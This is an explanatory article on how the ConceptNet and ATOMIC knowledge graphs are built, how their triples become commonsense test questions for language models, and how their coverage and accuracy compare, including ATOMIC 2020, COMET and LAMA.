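# ConceptNet and ATOMIC as sources for commonsense tests of language models

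## ConceptNet, ATOMIC and the steps from stored fact to test question

ConceptNet and ATOMIC are two large, freely available collections of everyday knowledge that computers can search. ConceptNet holds mostly facts about words and things, such as that a net is for catching fish or that a dog has a tail. ATOMIC holds expectations about people, such as that someone who is complimented will probably feel flattered. Their makers wanted to give computers common sense, the knowledge that people assume others share and seldom state. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used both collections to build tests of language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce words. The researchers turn a stored fact into a question, or probe, and take the answer as a sign of what the model has learned.

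Both collections are knowledge graphs, which store facts as phrases joined by labelled links. Each fact is a triple made up of a head phrase, a relation and a tail phrase, as in (net, UsedFor, catching fish). The relation, here UsedFor, labels how the head is connected to the tail. The triples form a graph because one phrase can occur in many of them. A program can follow one link from *net* to *catching fish* and another from there to other things people use to catch fish.

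### ConceptNet

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense (OMCS), a project that the MIT Media Lab started in 1999. Cyc, the best-known earlier attempt to collect commonsense knowledge, relied on a small team of specialists who wrote facts in formal logic. Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, argued that every ordinary person already has this knowledge, so a project could ask the public for it over the web. Volunteers would not learn a logical language, so OMCS let them write in plain English, preferably in sentences that "even a child could understand".

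The site offered about 25 activities. In one, volunteers read a two-sentence story (Bob had a cold, Bob went to the doctor) and added whatever a reader would need to know, such as that people with colds sneeze or that the doctor might have worn a white coat. Other activities used templates, fixed sentence patterns with a gap, such as "A hammer is for ___" or "Somewhere you find a bed is ___". Programs could parse template answers more easily, but Singh worried that templates alone would capture only the kinds of knowledge their designers had already thought of, so he kept both forms. By 2002, about 8,000 people had contributed some 400,000 items. Singh sorted them by sentence pattern and found that 14.4% described plans and routines, 11.9% causes and functions, and about 10% places, while a third fitted none of his patterns.

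The first ConceptNet, in 2004, was a parsed version of OMCS. Later versions took in a great deal more. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, list seven kinds of source:

- OMCS and its sister projects in other languages
- Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary
- online games that collect common knowledge from their players
- WordNet, a database of word meanings, with its counterparts in other languages
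- a Japanese dictionary
- OpenCyc, the open part of Cyc
- some facts from the information boxes of Wikipedia

ConceptNet 5.5 contains over 21 million triples, 18.1 million of them from Wiktionary. Most of it is therefore multilingual dictionary data, with a smaller collection of commonsense knowledge, although Speer and colleagues credit OMCS and the games with much of ConceptNet's character.

The relations are also lopsided. Speer and colleagues count 36 core relations, although their printed list has 35 and omits HasSubevent, which is in the graph. A test builder would look for some of these, such as UsedFor, AtLocation, CapableOf, Causes and HasPrerequisite. Others are about words, such as Synonym or FormOf, which links *slept* to *sleep*. In *Understanding Substructures in Commonsense Relations in ConceptNet*, Shen and Kejriwal (2022) found that RelatedTo, Synonym and FormOf made up four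 fifths of a random sample of 4 million triples from version 5.7. The sample had 13,212 triples for UsedFor, 4,497 for AtLocation and 3,705 for Causes.

Each triple also has a weight, which is only partly a confidence score. In the thread *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?* (Liu, 2015), Speer explained that a triple gains weight when several people enter it or several sources contain it. The weight is the sum of each source's contribution. ConceptNet's developers set the sizes of these contributions ad hoc, and in their list of frequently asked questions they call the weights "made-up numbers". The resulting weights are uneven. For example, (leather, IsA, a material) has a weight of 4.9 from seven contributors, while (one instance of a vessel, IsA, a ship) has 2.0 from a single person.

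Another design choice that matters for tests is that ConceptNet usually doesn't record which meaning of a phrase its contributor had in mind, so the lead on a dog and the lead in a pipe share an entry. Speer and colleagues chose this so that programs could match entries directly against ordinary text, which is just as ambiguous. Since version 5.7, ConceptNet has recorded word senses where a source supplies them, but much of the data remains ambiguous.

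### ATOMIC

In *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) set out to collect knowledge about the causes and effects of people's actions. They estimate that such relations make up only about 1% of ConceptNet.

ATOMIC starts from 24,313 short phrases describing events, each with a verb at its core. The phrases come from stories, blogs, books, Google's counts of word sequences and the idioms in Wiktionary. Only common phrases were included, with a threshold of 5 occurrences for the stories and 100 for the blogs, and only the top 10,000 from Google's list. The researchers replaced mentions of people with PersonX, PersonY and so on, and rarer details with a blank, as in "drinks ___ in the morning". Where a phrase involved several people, three crowdworkers (people paid per small online task) decided which mentions referred to the same person, because PersonX breaking PersonX's arm is a different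 event from PersonX breaking PersonY's.

Other crowdworkers then answered questions about each event in their own words, for example what PersonX would probably want to do next. Up to three people answered each question, and each could give up to four answers. The questions correspond to nine if-then relations. An *x* at the start of a relation's name refers to PersonX, and an *o* refers to others, who may not be mentioned in the event phrase. For example, if someone calls for help, somebody else presumably hears it.

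| Relation | What it records | Event | Example tail from Sap and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | why PersonX does it | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | to be nice |
| xNeed | what PersonX has to do first | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | put the coffee in the filter |
| xAttr | what the act suggests about PersonX | PersonX calls the police | lawful |
| xReact | how PersonX feels afterwards | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | good |
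| xWant | what PersonX wants to do next | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | chat with PersonY |
| xEffect | what happens to PersonX as a result | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | gets thanked |
| oReact | how others feel afterwards | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | flattered |
| oWant | what others want to do next | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | compliment PersonX back |
| oEffect | what happens to others as a result | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | smile |

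A want is something a person chooses to do, such as returning a compliment, while an effect, such as smiling or being thanked, happens without the person choosing it.

The work produced 877,108 triples, an average of about four for each event and relation. Sap and colleagues did not look for a single right answer. They treat the tails as a spread of likely inferences, and other crowdworkers judged about 86% of a sample valid. Since everybody wrote freely, wordings rarely coincide: of 309,515 distinct phrases in the graph, only 47,356 occur more than once. (A later version, ATOMIC 2020, adds facts about physical objects.)

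### Reporting bias

Sap and colleagues decided against having a program collect ATOMIC's contents from existing text, which would have been cheaper, because people rarely write down the obvious. This systematic gap between how often people write about something and how often it occurs is called reporting bias.

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), measured the gap with Google's counts from about a trillion words of web text. *Murdered* occurs 2.8 million times and *breathed* 725,000 times. *Was late* occurs 368,922 times and *was on time* 23,997 times. A program that assumed that text reflects how often things happen would conclude that murder is more common than breathing. They explain the gap partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People rarely mention that a pencil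 is yellow or that a man has two legs, but they do mention a blue pencil or a man with one leg. People also write about what they care about. Some knowledge is hardly ever written down, such as the fact that a solid object cannot be in two places at once, which children grasp before they can talk.

A hand-built graph is useful to test builders because it contains plain facts that are hard to extract from text, and a system trained on text would probably be weak on those same facts. Questions taken from text would tend to cover facts that text already repeats.

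Asking people reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. People think of *lion attacks human* more readily than *lion drinks water*, a pair that *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) uses to illustrate how human associations and commonsense collections mix striking facts with typical ones. The bias also enters ATOMIC through its events. Crowdworkers supplied the tails, but the events came from text and had to be frequent there, so crowdworkers were unlikely to see events too dull for stories and blogs.

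The original hope that a hand-built graph would reliably contain what a text-trained model lacks has also become harder to take for granted. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models of their day did better than raw text at judging things that are frequent but unspoken, yet overrated very rare ones. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked larger models, including GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some forms of reporting bias. However, colour is a narrow test, and the models in both papers are several generations old.

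### Two triples on their way to a test

Suppose a researcher wants to make multiple-choice questions from (net, UsedFor, catching fish) in ConceptNet and (PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, oWant, compliment PersonX back) in ATOMIC. This takes five steps: choose relations, filter the triples, turn them into sentences, find distractors (the wrong options) and have people check the results. Some tests skip a step; for example, a cloze item, which is a sentence with a word removed for the model to supply, needs no distractors.

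#### Choosing relations

UsedFor is an easy choice, because "What is a net for?" has recognisable answers. RelatedTo has to be left out, because links such as the one between *learn* and *erudition* don't yield sensible questions. Removing RelatedTo, Synonym and FormOf removes most of the graph, and the remaining relations determine the subject of the test. A test built from UsedFor and AtLocation covers objects and places but not time or feelings, even if its title implies a broader scope. Even within a chosen relation, the test is limited by the graph's coverage, meaning how much of that kind of knowledge the graph contains.

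The compliment poses a different problem because ATOMIC separates three responses that happen together in life. It lists returning the compliment under oWant, smiling under oEffect and feeling flattered under oReact. To answer a question based on oWant alone, a model must follow the distinction that ATOMIC's designers made, but a person might well answer "smile" when asked what PersonY will want to do.

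#### Filtering triples

ConceptNet needs filtering because anyone could contribute. It contains (a creek, AtLocation, an old rocking chair) and (a frying pan, UsedFor, teach kids about drugs), the second presumably inspired by the American television advertisement that compared a brain on drugs to a frying egg. Filtering by weight can't separate these triples from a sensible one like (a laundry room, UsedFor, doing the laundry), because all three have a weight of 1.0 and any threshold would keep or remove them together. ConceptNet also contains offensive entries. Version 5.8 filters some of them, but stereotypes can look like ordinary triples.

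ConceptNet's entry for *net* may also mix the fishing net with net income and the net on a tennis court, so a filter that gathers everything about *net* can put unrelated facts into one question. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* describes how LAMA, a cloze test that draws on ConceptNet, keeps only triples whose tail is a single word. *Catching fish* has two words, so LAMA would exclude a good commonsense fact because of its length.

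The ATOMIC entry about the compliment has no weight, and a tail may come from a single crowdworker. A researcher could keep only the answers that two people gave independently, but this would favour short, stock replies, because a program that compares strings would count "compliment PersonX back" and "return the compliment" as different answers.

#### Turning triples into sentences

The UsedFor template "A [head] is used for [tail]" produces a natural sentence in "A net is used for catching fish", but other triples produce less natural ones. The volunteers' original sentences are often no better. For example, one LAMA item is "Something that might happen while analyzing something is ___", and the answer counted as correct is "education".

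A template can also put a fact's head and tail in the wrong order. ConceptNet's *Relations* page defines AtLocation with the place as the head and the thing in it as the tail, but its example, butter → refrigerator, has them the other way round. A researcher who writes a template from the definition will produce reversed questions, such as whether refrigerators are found in butter.

Direction also matters for the triple linking a net to catching fish. The answer to "What is a net used for?" is the tail, while the answer to "What do people use for catching fish?" is the head, and a rod, a trap or a spear would be as correct as a net. The triple is equally true either way, but it supports a single-answer question only if the other options are chosen carefully.

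In the ATOMIC triple, names replace the placeholders: "Alex pays Taylor a compliment. What will Taylor want to do next?" The crowdworker wrote the tail as a likely outcome, but in the test it becomes the correct answer. The question also leaves out the scene the crowdworker had in mind, which was probably friendly. If Alex is a stranger following Taylor down the street, Taylor will want to get away. The names also bring associations of sex, age or country that PersonX and PersonY did not have.

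#### Finding distractors

The simplest source of wrong options is other entries in the graph that use the same relation. For the net, these might be *driving*, *crossing water* and *doing the laundry*. All three are wrong, but the item is nearly worthless because *net* and *fish* often appear together in text, and a model can pick the right option from that association alone. The researcher therefore looks for options closer to the subject, such as *catching butterflies* or *dividing a tennis court*, but these are closer because nets really are used for them.

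A program typically checks whether (net, UsedFor, catching butterflies) is in the graph and, if it is not, treats the option as wrong. That inference is unsound because ConceptNet and ATOMIC, unlike an airline's timetable, do not list everything that exists. Usually a triple is missing because nobody happened to enter it. Sometimes the fact is there in other words, since ConceptNet 5.5 stores *drive* and *driving* as separate entries and a search for one can miss what is attached to the other.

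ConceptNet's developers expect the graph always to be incomplete. It records facts as false for only four relations: NotDesires, NotUsedFor, NotCapableOf and NotHasProperty. In Shen and Kejriwal's sample of 4 million triples, these relations account for 4,898. The graph cannot mark anything false for a relation like AtLocation, so the only evidence that a distractor in a question about places is wrong is that the graph has no triple for it.

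ATOMIC has gaps because of how its answers were collected. With three crowdworkers giving four answers each, an event can have at most twelve tails for one relation, so any further sensible answers are missing. As a wrong option for the question about Taylor, a program could borrow *dispatch some officers*, which is what others want when PersonX calls the police, but nobody would choose it. The program could instead borrow *chat with PersonY* from the xWant tails of the question's own event. With the names swapped, the option becomes "chat with Alex", which is about as good an answer as returning the compliment.

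#### Checking with people

Crowdworkers can catch much of this. If they see the net question with *catching butterflies* among the options and their answers split, the researcher can drop the item or replace the distractor. But crowdworkers who must pick one option will probably pick *catching fish*, because it is the most common use, and the item will stay in the test with a true statement marked as wrong. It then measures knowledge of the most typical use. To find the faulty distractor, the researcher would have to ask crowdworkers about each option separately.

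Keeping only the items that checkers agree on removes those on which sensible people differ, and with them much of what ATOMIC recorded when it stored several likely reactions to one event. The remaining items reflect the people who checked them. If all the checkers come from a place where people return compliments, they will approve the answer key for Alex and Taylor. Their answers won't show that people from a place where good manners call for playing a compliment down might choose another option.

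## What the two graphs cover: the ATOMIC 2020 comparison

Checking a test's questions can't make up for facts missing from the graph. The most detailed comparison of what ConceptNet and ATOMIC contain comes from a project to combine them. In *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) took all of ATOMIC, added a selection from ConceptNet and paid crowdworkers to write more than 300,000 new triples. They then compared the resulting graph, ATOMIC 2020, which has 1.33 million triples, with the two older graphs for accuracy and overlap.

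"COMET-ATOMIC 2020" assumes that no hand-built graph will cover everyday life completely. ATOMIC 2020 was built to collect what the language models of the time lacked, and it leaves out much that a model was expected to have learned already from text. Some of its gaps are therefore deliberate.

### What they took from ConceptNet

The English part of ConceptNet 5.7 has 3.4 million triples. About 90% of these are taxonomic, meaning that they place a thing in a class, or lexical, meaning that they are about words. Hwang and colleagues kept 172,000 triples, or about 5%. They removed:

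- dictionary knowledge, such as synonyms, antonyms, inflections and word origins
- class membership (IsA and InstanceOf), such as a tortilla being an example of flatbread
- RelatedTo and LocatedNear, which they thought a language model could easily recover from words that occur together
- DistinctFrom, because its meaning was too vague
- NotCapableOf and NotHasProperty, which they regarded as little more than relationships between words
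- geographical facts, such as Shenzhen being in China
- triples with a weight of 0.5 or less, which had proved unreliable in a pilot

These choices follow from defining common sense as knowledge that people gain by observing the world and dealing with it. That definition excludes the fact that a mango is a fruit, which most people would probably call common sense. The choices also make safe distractors harder to find, because only one of ConceptNet's four relations for false facts, NotDesires, remains. The weight threshold was too low to filter out oddities such as the frying-pan triple.

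Crowdworkers checked a random tenth of the triples in each selected relation and accepted at least 93% of those added to ATOMIC 2020 unedited. For CapableOf, HasProperty and MotivatedByGoal, they reviewed the triples one by one, partly to remove prejudiced descriptions of people. AtLocation, CapableOf, HasProperty, Desires and NotDesires kept their original meaning. Hwang and colleagues renamed or merged the other relations. UsedFor became ObjectUse, HasPrerequisite became xNeed, and MadeUpOf combined MadeOf, PartOf and some of HasA.

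### Large and small relations

ATOMIC 2020 has 23 relations in three groups.

| Group | Relations | Triples | Largest relation | Smallest relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 9 | 923,657 | xAttr (148,194) | oReact (67,236) |
| Physical | 7 | 208,316 | ObjectUse (165,590) | Desires (2,737), NotDesires (2,838), MadeUpOf (3,345) |
| Event | 7 | 199,140 | HinderedBy (106,658) | xReason (334), Causes (376) |

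The social group consists of ATOMIC's nine relations, with about 34,000 new triples added to them. All nine relations are large, whereas in each of the other two groups a single relation holds most of the triples. Crowdworkers wrote the triples for both of those dominant relations as part of the project.

ObjectUse makes up four fifths of the physical group. Crowdworkers read an event, listed two to four things a person would need for it, and explained what each was for. For *PersonX eats popcorn*, one answer was a popcorn bucket, for holding popcorn. Other crowdworkers then saw only the object and thought of an unusual but feasible use, such as wearing the bucket as a hat. The other six physical relations came from ConceptNet and have about 43,000 triples in total, including 20,221 for AtLocation, 7,968 for CapableOf and 5,617 for HasProperty. A test builder would therefore find much more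 about what objects are used for than about what they consist of or what properties they have.

HinderedBy, which records what might stop somebody from reaching a goal, makes up just over half of the event group. For example, crowdworkers gave reasons why PersonX can't adopt a cat despite wanting to: PersonX is allergic, there are no pet stores nearby, or the landlord forbids pets. The instructions ruled out death as a reason, since it would hinder every goal. The rest of the group includes relations for what comes before and after an event, the steps within an event (HasSubEvent) and words that could fill a blank, such as *burglar* in "PersonX catches ___ in the act".

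ATOMIC 2020 has only 376 Causes triples because Hwang and colleagues split ConceptNet's Causes triples between two relations. Triples that don't involve people, such as bad weather leading to a power cut, stayed under Causes, and those about what happens to a person went to xEffect. ATOMIC 2020 therefore contains much more causal knowledge than those 376 triples, but nearly all of it concerns people. A researcher who wants questions about weather, fire or rust has very little to draw on.

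### How many of the triples are true

To measure accuracy, Hwang and colleagues drew 3,000 random triples from each of four graphs. The fourth, TransOMCS, uses ConceptNet's relations and contains 18.48 million triples that a program extracted from sentences on sites such as Wikipedia, Yelp and Reddit. For ConceptNet, they used a commonsense subset of 300,000 triples, so their results don't cover the other three million or so English triples.

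The ATOMIC 2020 paper turned each relation into a readable phrase, so AtLocation became "located or found at/in/on". Three crowdworkers, from a pool of 173 who had passed a qualifying test, then rated each triple as "always or often true", "sometimes or likely true", "far-fetched or never true" or "invalid", or declined to judge it. A triple was accepted if a majority chose either of the two "true" ratings, "always or often" or "sometimes or likely".

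The raters accepted 91.3% of the triples from ATOMIC 2020, 88.5% from ATOMIC, 88.6% from ConceptNet and 41.7% from TransOMCS, which was extracted from text. The difference between ATOMIC 2020 and ATOMIC was not statistically significant. The raters rejected 10.0% of ATOMIC's triples and 7.5% of ConceptNet's, so a random sample of 1,000 triples from either graph would include about 75 to 100 that most people think wrong or senseless. Even among the 1% of TransOMCS triples that its makers ranked highest, the raters accepted only 65.3%.

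Some relations scored well below the average. In ConceptNet the worst was PartOf, at 71.9%, followed by HasA at 77.5%. The worst in ATOMIC 2020 was MadeUpOf, at 75.4%, which combines MadeOf with data from both of those relations. Knowledge of parts and materials is therefore comparatively unreliable as well as scarce. The next lowest in ATOMIC 2020 were xEffect at 80.8% and ObjectUse and xWant at 82.3%. Hwang and colleagues attribute the ObjectUse score to the unusual uses it includes. Raters had to say whether a popcorn bucket is used as a hat, rather than whether it could be, and they tended to call the idea far-fetched. ConceptNet's UsedFor, which doesn't deliberately include unusual uses, reached 96.3%.

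An accepted triple is also not necessarily a good basis for an answer key. Most of the accepted social triples were rated "sometimes or likely true", while physical triples leaned slightly towards "always or often". For example, one stored obstacle to PersonX writing stories is that PersonX can't read, which is reasonable unless PersonX has written stories before. Such a triple would count as correct in the accuracy study, but the correct answer to a multiple-choice question must be better than every alternative.

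The raters also disagreed with one another at times. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A larger survey suggests that more careful raters would not remove all of this disagreement. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) used ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people in the United States, with about 23 people rating each statement. The statements included 581 from ConceptNet and 697 from ATOMIC. People said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would, and the two answers were combined to score how commonsensical the statement was. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into two random halves, the scores from the two halves correlated at only 0.60. This figure covers all seven of their sources, which include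 aphorisms and campaign emails, so it may be too low for the graphs alone. People agreed more about the physical world than about social life, which fits the pattern in the ratings of ATOMIC 2020.

### How much the graphs overlap

Hwang and colleagues measured overlap with two figures. Each compares a source graph with a target graph:

- Coverage precision is the share of the source's triples that also occur in the target.
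- Coverage recall is the share of the target's triples that also occur in the source.

Suppose a source graph has four triples, a target graph has ten, and two triples are in both. Coverage precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and coverage recall is 2 out of 10, or 20%. The word *precision* can mislead, because the two source triples missing from the target may still be true.

Before comparing triples, Hwang and colleagues matched the relations by hand. A program then put the phrases in lower case, dropped punctuation and words like *the*, reduced the rest to their dictionary forms and removed PersonX from the beginning. After this, ATOMIC's "PersonX eats breakfast" matches ConceptNet's "eat breakfast".

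By this measure, ATOMIC and ConceptNet barely overlap. About 900 triples appear in both, which is 0.1% of ATOMIC's triples and 0.3% of the ConceptNet subset's. The main reason is probably that ATOMIC is about people's behaviour, while ConceptNet is mostly about objects and words.

The wording matters too, because the program can't recognise a paraphrase. Most phrases in ATOMIC occur only once there, so exact matches with another graph were unlikely. For this reason, Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021) left ATOMIC out of their overlap calculation in *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*. Their result for WordNet and ConceptNet suggests how much matching by label can miss. WordNet is one of ConceptNet's sources, yet the two shared only 2.6% of their combined triples. The figure would have been about 14% if ConceptNet had contained every WordNet triple in the same form. The true overlap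 between ATOMIC and ConceptNet is therefore likely to be higher than 0.3%, but these figures don't show by how much.

ATOMIC 2020 has a coverage recall of 47.8% for ConceptNet, compared with 0.3% for ATOMIC, but nearly all of the improvement probably comes from the 172,000 triples that Hwang and colleagues copied from ConceptNet into ATOMIC 2020. The 47.8% amounts to about 143,000 triples, fewer than they copied, so it is not independent evidence of broad coverage. Similarly, ATOMIC 2020 has a recall of 100.1% for ATOMIC because it includes all of ATOMIC. The figure exceeds 100% because several triples in one graph can match the same triple in the other.

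The graphs' coverage looks worse when measured against an outside source. In *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization*, He, Fang and colleagues (2022) found that only 0.34% of the concepts in Probase, a very large web-derived catalogue of things and the categories they belong to, appear in ATOMIC's head phrases, and 0.76% in ATOMIC 2020's. Probase includes phrases as specific as *caffeinated beverage*, so neither graph should be expected to come near 100%. But He and colleagues also show that a graph can cover one event and miss a similar one. According to ATOMIC 2020, someone who gets the flu will want to get hydrated, but the graph has no such triple for someone who gets a cold.

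### Which kinds of knowledge are missing

Ilievski and colleagues surveyed 20 sources of commonsense knowledge and sorted their relations into 13 dimensions, or broad kinds of knowledge. For example, UsedFor and CapableOf are both in the utility dimension, while xWant and Desires are in the dimension for desires and goals. The researchers then counted how many triples each of seven sources has in each dimension.

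Their counts confirm that little of ConceptNet is useful to a test builder. Without the dimensions for words, similarity, opposites, classes and vague relatedness, about 216,000 of its roughly 3.4 million triples remain. The table below uses their counts for ConceptNet and ATOMIC, with some dimensions split or renamed. The ATOMIC 2020 figures are sums of Hwang and colleagues' counts for the matching relations.

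| Kind of knowledge | ConceptNet | ATOMIC | ATOMIC 2020 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people want or intend | 20,000 | 244,000 | 308,000 | Good |
| What an event requires and leads to, including feelings | 71,000 | 346,000 | 532,000 | Good for people, poor for physical processes |
| What an act suggests about a person | not separate | 143,000 | 148,000 | Good |
| What can prevent a goal | not separate | none | 107,000 | Good only in ATOMIC 2020 |
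| What things are for and can do | 69,000 | none | 174,000 | Good, but with many unusual uses |
| Where things are | 28,000 | none | 20,000 | Moderate |
| What things are like | 9,000 | none | 6,000 | Poor |
| Parts and materials | 19,000 | none | 3,000 | Poor, and less accurate |
| Who or what creates a thing | 300 | none | none | Very poor |
| How two things compare | none | none | none | Absent |
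| What kind of thing something is | 244,000 | none | removed | Good only in ConceptNet |

The second row corresponds to what Ilievski and colleagues call temporal knowledge. It includes xNeed, xEffect and xReact, so a triple about somebody feeling tired after a run counts as temporal, but none of the relations gives the length of an event. Nor does any relation give quantities such as the number of legs on a spider. Neither graph has a relation meant for comparisons, such as a lion being larger than a cat. Of all the sources in the survey, only WebChild, which a program extracted from the web, has explicit comparisons.

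The counts indicate which relations have enough triples to build a test after a researcher discards the bad ones. A strict filter leaves plenty of the 165,590 ObjectUse triples, but it may not leave enough of the 3,345 MadeUpOf triples, a quarter of which are doubtful. A large count doesn't guarantee that a kind of knowledge is well covered, as the example of the cold and the flu shows.

Ilievski and colleagues also tested whether a language model already had each kind of knowledge. They made three-option questions from the triples of five sources and gave them to RoBERTa, a model from 2019, without training it on such questions. Guessing would score about 33%. RoBERTa scored 90.1% on lexical questions, which supports Hwang and colleagues' decision to leave out facts about words. It scored 57.0% on taxonomic questions, lower than on utility (67.9%) or parts and wholes (67.5%), both of which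 Hwang and colleagues had kept. The assumption that a model could easily recover such knowledge from text was therefore less safe for class membership than for facts about words. The comparison is rough, because scores also depend on how plausible the wrong options are. RoBERTa did poorly on desires and goals (48.0%), temporal knowledge (47.2%) and qualities (45.5%), where many of the questions came from ATOMIC.

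### COMET: training a model to write triples

If a graph can never be complete, one alternative is to train a language model to extend it. Antoine Bosselut and colleagues introduced a method for this, called COMET, in 2019. The model receives a head phrase and a relation, such as *take a nap* and Causes, and learns to produce the tail, such as *have energy*. After training on many thousands of examples, it can write tails for heads that are not in the graph.

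Hwang and colleagues trained two models in this way on each of the four graphs: GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and BART, with about 400 million. They used different heads for training and testing, so that a model couldn't simply repeat what it had seen. Crowdworkers then judged 5,000 of the generated triples for each graph.

| Graph | GPT2-XL without training on triples | GPT2-XL after training | BART after training |
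|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 36.6% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| ATOMIC | 38.3% | 64.1% | 83.1% |
| ConceptNet | 50.3% | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| TransOMCS | 28.7% | 26.9% | 23.8% |

Each percentage is the share of triples that the raters accepted. GPT2-XL initially scored higher on ConceptNet than on either version of ATOMIC, which suggests that it had learned more of ConceptNet's kind of knowledge from text. Training on the millions of unreliable examples in TransOMCS made the output slightly worse and was less useful than training on far fewer good ones.

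The most striking result was for HinderedBy triples, which describe obstacles. Raters judged 378 that the untrained GPT2-XL had completed and found 1.3% plausible, or about five. For BART after training, the figure was 85%. Hwang and colleagues took this as evidence that graph builders should collect kinds of knowledge that models can't yet express. However, the gap reflects the change of model as well as the training.

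It is also unclear what the training taught. A model that has never seen a HinderedBy triple may have learned that allergies keep people from having cats, but not what sort of phrase the prompt requires. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this, suggesting that COMET may be less a way of giving a model new knowledge than of teaching it to express what it has already learned from text. One of their control experiments shows that both the text and the triples matter. A version of BART trained on ATOMIC 2020 alone, with no earlier training on ordinary text, reached 54.9%, well below the normal version's 84.5% but above GPT2-XL without training on the triples. Presumably a model can get quite far by learning that certain tails, such as *happy* or *to say thank you*, suit many events.

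COMET also made mistakes that suggest it sometimes relied on the wording of an event rather than the situation it describes. When He and colleagues asked a version trained on ATOMIC 2020 about getting chickenpox, it connected the cause with chickens rather than with being near somebody ill, although the graph has a triple giving that cause for catching a cold.

### Language models as a source of everyday facts

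Hwang and colleagues also tested GPT-3, then the largest language model available, with 175 billion parameters. They gave it five examples of each relation, without further training. Raters accepted 73.0% of its triples, nearly 12 points below the trained BART, which the researchers presented as proof that good hand-built knowledge was still valuable. The result is now mainly of historical interest. Even then, GPT-3 needed only five examples per relation to do as well as a GPT2-XL trained on more than a million triples, which fits the idea that much of the difficulty lay in understanding the request.

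Researchers soon began to use models to write the graphs. The online catalogue *Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* lists a variant called ATOMIC10x that its makers distilled from GPT-3. More recent work has drawn far more from models, mostly encyclopedic facts. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a graph of 100 million triples drawn from GPT-4.1. A program prompted the model for all the facts it could give about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then did the same for each new name in the answers. This took 18 days and cost $14,136. In an automated check of a sample, 75.5% of the triples were true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false.

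That is less accurate than ATOMIC or ConceptNet, but a claim about a minor historical figure is easier to get wrong than one about why people drink water. Newer models also do better when they write less. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked 20 models to state all the facts they knew about subjects with Wikipedia articles, and compared the answers with Wikipedia and other web pages. The reference pages supported 84.4% of GPT-5.4's triples (its precision), and GPT-5.4 mentioned 26.4% of the reference facts (its recall). No model had a recall above 35%.

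Low recall doesn't show that the models lacked the other facts. The reference collection had about 110 facts per subject, many of which a well-informed person wouldn't think to mention. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% when it was set to reason for longer, largely because it left fewer answers empty and wrote more triples in the others. A graph written by a model therefore poses the same problem with distractors for test builders as one written by volunteers.

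The closest recent counterpart to ATOMIC comes from *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and covers daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote if-then triples about subjects such as food, weddings and family life, in English and in each country's own language. Two people from each country judged samples. They found between 81.0% (Indonesia) and 96.6% (England) of the sampled English triples correct. In the other four languages, the range was from 70.7% for Indonesian to 85.2% for Chinese.

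The English scores are close to the 88.5% that crowdworkers gave ATOMIC, although the raters, topics and instructions differ. It is therefore no longer reasonable to assume that a language model can't produce facts like ATOMIC's. Tonga and colleagues had asked for local customs, but many of the correct triples were not specific to the country. For Egypt, the judges found 82.8% of the Arabic triples correct but only 13.4% culturally specific.

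Researchers still build on ATOMIC 2020, but its triples don't always help current models. In *MMCOMET*, Kim, Cabral and colleagues (2026) added pictures to 989,000 of the triples and tested whether these helped models answer questions about what is happening in an image. When they gave three models the most relevant triples as text alone, accuracy fell for two, from 65.3% to 62.7% and from 72.1% to 71.1%, and rose for the third, from 73.8% to 74.1%. With the pictures included, all three did slightly better than they had without any triples. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the fact that a triple that is usually true of a situation can be wrong for the one in the photograph.

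## LAMA: fill-in-the-blank sentences from ConceptNet

LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) is a collection of fill-in-the-blank (cloze) sentences, some made from ConceptNet. In *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, Safavi and Koutra (2021) describe it as one of the earliest and most widely used tests of its kind.

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA to test whether a language model could serve as a knowledge graph. They define a model as knowing a fact if it can supply the missing tail in a sentence that expresses the fact. Most of LAMA comes from Wikidata and Wikipedia and covers facts such as where somebody was born. The ConceptNet part has 11,458 triples with 16 relations, including UsedFor, AtLocation, CapableOf and Causes.

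### Making the items

Petroni and colleagues wrote their own templates for the Wikidata facts, but for ConceptNet they used the volunteers' sentences in OMCS. For each triple, they looked for a sentence containing both the head and the tail, picked one at random if several qualified, and replaced the tail with a blank. For example, (pond, UsedFor, fish) became "A pond is for ___", with *fish* as the answer.

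A sentence can contain both phrases from a triple and still express something else. The dataset *lama primed negated*, which contains LAMA items and altered versions of them, lists "Eel is ___ snake" under AtLocation, with the answer *water*. The triple presumably records that eels live in water, but the volunteer was comparing an eel to a water snake. The dataset also lists "The ___ are singing" under UsedFor, with the answer *birds*. A model can complete both sentences without knowing where eels live or what singing is for.

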